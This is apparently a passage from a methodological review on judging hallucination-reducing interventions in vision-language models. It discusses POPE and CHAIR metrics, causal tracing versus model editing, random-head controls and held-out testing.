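Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, recommends reporting precision, recall, F1 and the share of "yes" answers with POPE, and caption length and supported content with CHAIR. Together, such measures distinguish most of the explanations:

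| What the intervention did | False "yes" | Present objects missed | "Yes" answers | Coverage in captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved use of the image | fewer | no more than before | closer to the true share | same or higher |
| Shifted answers towards "no" | fewer | more | fewer | not measured |
| Shifted answers towards "yes" | more | fewer | more | not measured |
| Shortened captions | not measured | not measured | not measured | usually lower |

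An intervention can do two of these things at once. If false "yes" answers fall by ten points and missed objects rise by three, the model may have both improved and become more cautious. Researchers can check for this by moving the unmodified model's threshold until it misses as many present objects as the modified model does. Any remaining difference in false "yes" answers is due to something other than the threshold. For captions, they can cut the original captions to the length of the new ones, or compare the two sets at equal coverage.

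By these measures, Li and colleagues' middle-layer injection did better in LLaVA-1.5's captions, where coverage rose slightly, than Liu and colleagues' pathway suppression did on yes/no questions.

Shifting a model's output threshold can reduce false "yes" answers without showing what caused them. If the model favours "yes" whatever the picture shows, the shift corrects the actual fault. But it also reduces false "yes" answers caused by a misleading kitchen scene or a badly encoded kettle. To show that a general preference for "yes" is responsible, one would have to find the same preference across unrelated images and objects.

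### An intervention can work far from the source

Suppose the image encoder represents the kettle's handle as a cup, and this causes the false "yes". Subtracting 1.5 from the final score for "yes" could still correct the answer, because every earlier influence passes through that score and can be overridden there. The correction therefore doesn't show that the error arose in the last layer.

In 2023, researchers tested the assumption directly on factual knowledge in text-only models. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to find the layers that seemed to store facts, then edited the weights there to replace true facts with false ones. The edits worked, and many readers took this as confirmation of the tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits worked better where tracing had found a stronger effect. They used 652 facts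 known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. Their measure of success was

rewrite score = increase in the new answer's probability ÷ largest possible increase

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Edits to layers 4 to 9 could change facts that tracing had located in layers 16 to 20.

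Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at one location does not show whether success grows with the strength of the localisation, whether editing that location is necessary, or whether another location would work better. Their own figures are limited because the average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. However, they found the same overall pattern with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets.

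The same paper contains a partial reply. Causal tracing identifies which state restores a true answer after the subject's name has been damaged, whereas the edit writes a new, false answer. When Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to match, by damaging the name and training the edit to restore the true answer, the edit's success was related to the tracing effect, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better. Causal tracing can therefore correctly show where a fact passes through the network and still be a poor guide to where to change it.

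*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) challenges the random control more directly. An earlier method had selected attention heads in a language model that seemed to represent truthfulness, and a simple edit worked much better at those heads than at random ones. The new experiment instead searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. With these edits, the selected heads did nearly as well as aligning the full model, but 16 random heads were often just as effective as the selected ones. Without the random heads for comparison, the selected heads' performance would have looked like strong evidence for the location.

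Yang and colleagues found some contrary evidence in VLMs. Fine-tuning the hallucination heads they selected worked far better than fine-tuning random heads. This suggests that the location mattered for their training procedure, although a more thorough search might have found an effective change at the random heads too.

An optimised edit can add information that was not at that location before, so its success mainly shows what later layers respond to. Removing a head's output, or replacing it with the value from a matched photograph, adds nothing designed to produce the desired answer. If this corrects the error, it is better evidence that the original output contributed to it. Even then, the head may only be passing on a mistake from the image encoder.

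Bendre and colleagues found a wide gap between these places in one VLM, LLaVA-1.5-7B. A probe could detect the object's presence by layer 8 and a false "yes" by layer 12, but the shift from visual contrastive decoding peaked at layer 19, and later layers removed about four fifths of it. They acknowledge that this gap alone is not decisive, because information added late can still correct an answer. The measurements also apply the model's final output step to intermediate hidden states, so the exact size of the peak may not mean much.

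### Controls that make the inference stronger

A random control should match the selected set in the number of components, their layers and the size of the change. Drawing many random sets is better than drawing one, because a single set may happen to include an important head or damage the model unusually badly. The selected set can then be ranked among them. If it beats all of 1,000 random sets on new questions, luck is an unlikely explanation. When the edit involves training or optimisation, the random components need the same amount of it. Even a well-matched control doesn't rule out a general shift towards answering "no", as the suppression experiment by Liu and colleagues showed.

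The edit should be tested on new questions because selecting the highest-scoring heads can create an apparent effect by itself. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads. If none of them affected hallucination, but measurement error gave each one an apparent effect with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the 20 highest-scoring heads would seem to have an average effect of about 2.4 points. That effect would vanish on new photographs. The new questions must not be used to choose the heads, the strength of the edit or the stopping point. They should also include different objects and question formats, since the heads that matter for yes/no questions may not matter for captions.

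Testing in both directions means trying to produce the error as well as remove it. Suo and colleagues can reverse the sign of their edit, which lowers hallucination with one sign and raises it with the other. This is better evidence than a reduction alone, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to have opposite effects. But it doesn't identify what the edit changes. They derived the edit's direction by comparing hidden states from clear and noisy versions of the same photographs, so it may control how strongly the model responds to a degraded image. A separate part of the network controls when the edit is applied, and it was trained on captions ranked by CHAIRi, a measure that can favour captions with fewer objects. Measuring coverage with each sign would show whether the edit also controls how much the model mentions.

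Huang recommends comparing a steering direction with random directions of the same size, and describes a study that moved statements from true to false and from false to true. The equivalent for the kitchen example is to do the exchange with the plain picture in both directions, and to ask about other objects to rule out a general push towards "yes".

The most demanding test is to predict which errors removing the head will correct before removing it. Suppose two new kitchen photographs without cups both have a "yes" minus "no" difference of +1.0. A researcher measures the head's direct contribution, with everything else held at its ordinary value, and finds +3.0 on the first photograph and +0.4 on the second. If the head causes the first error and nothing compensates, removing it should lower the first score to −2.0 and the second to +0.6, so only the first answer should change. If the first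 score falls only to +0.1, the prediction has failed, and the 2.1 shortfall suggests that other components have compensated. If removing the head instead causes a general shift towards "no", either both answers should change or neither should, because both photographs start at the same score.
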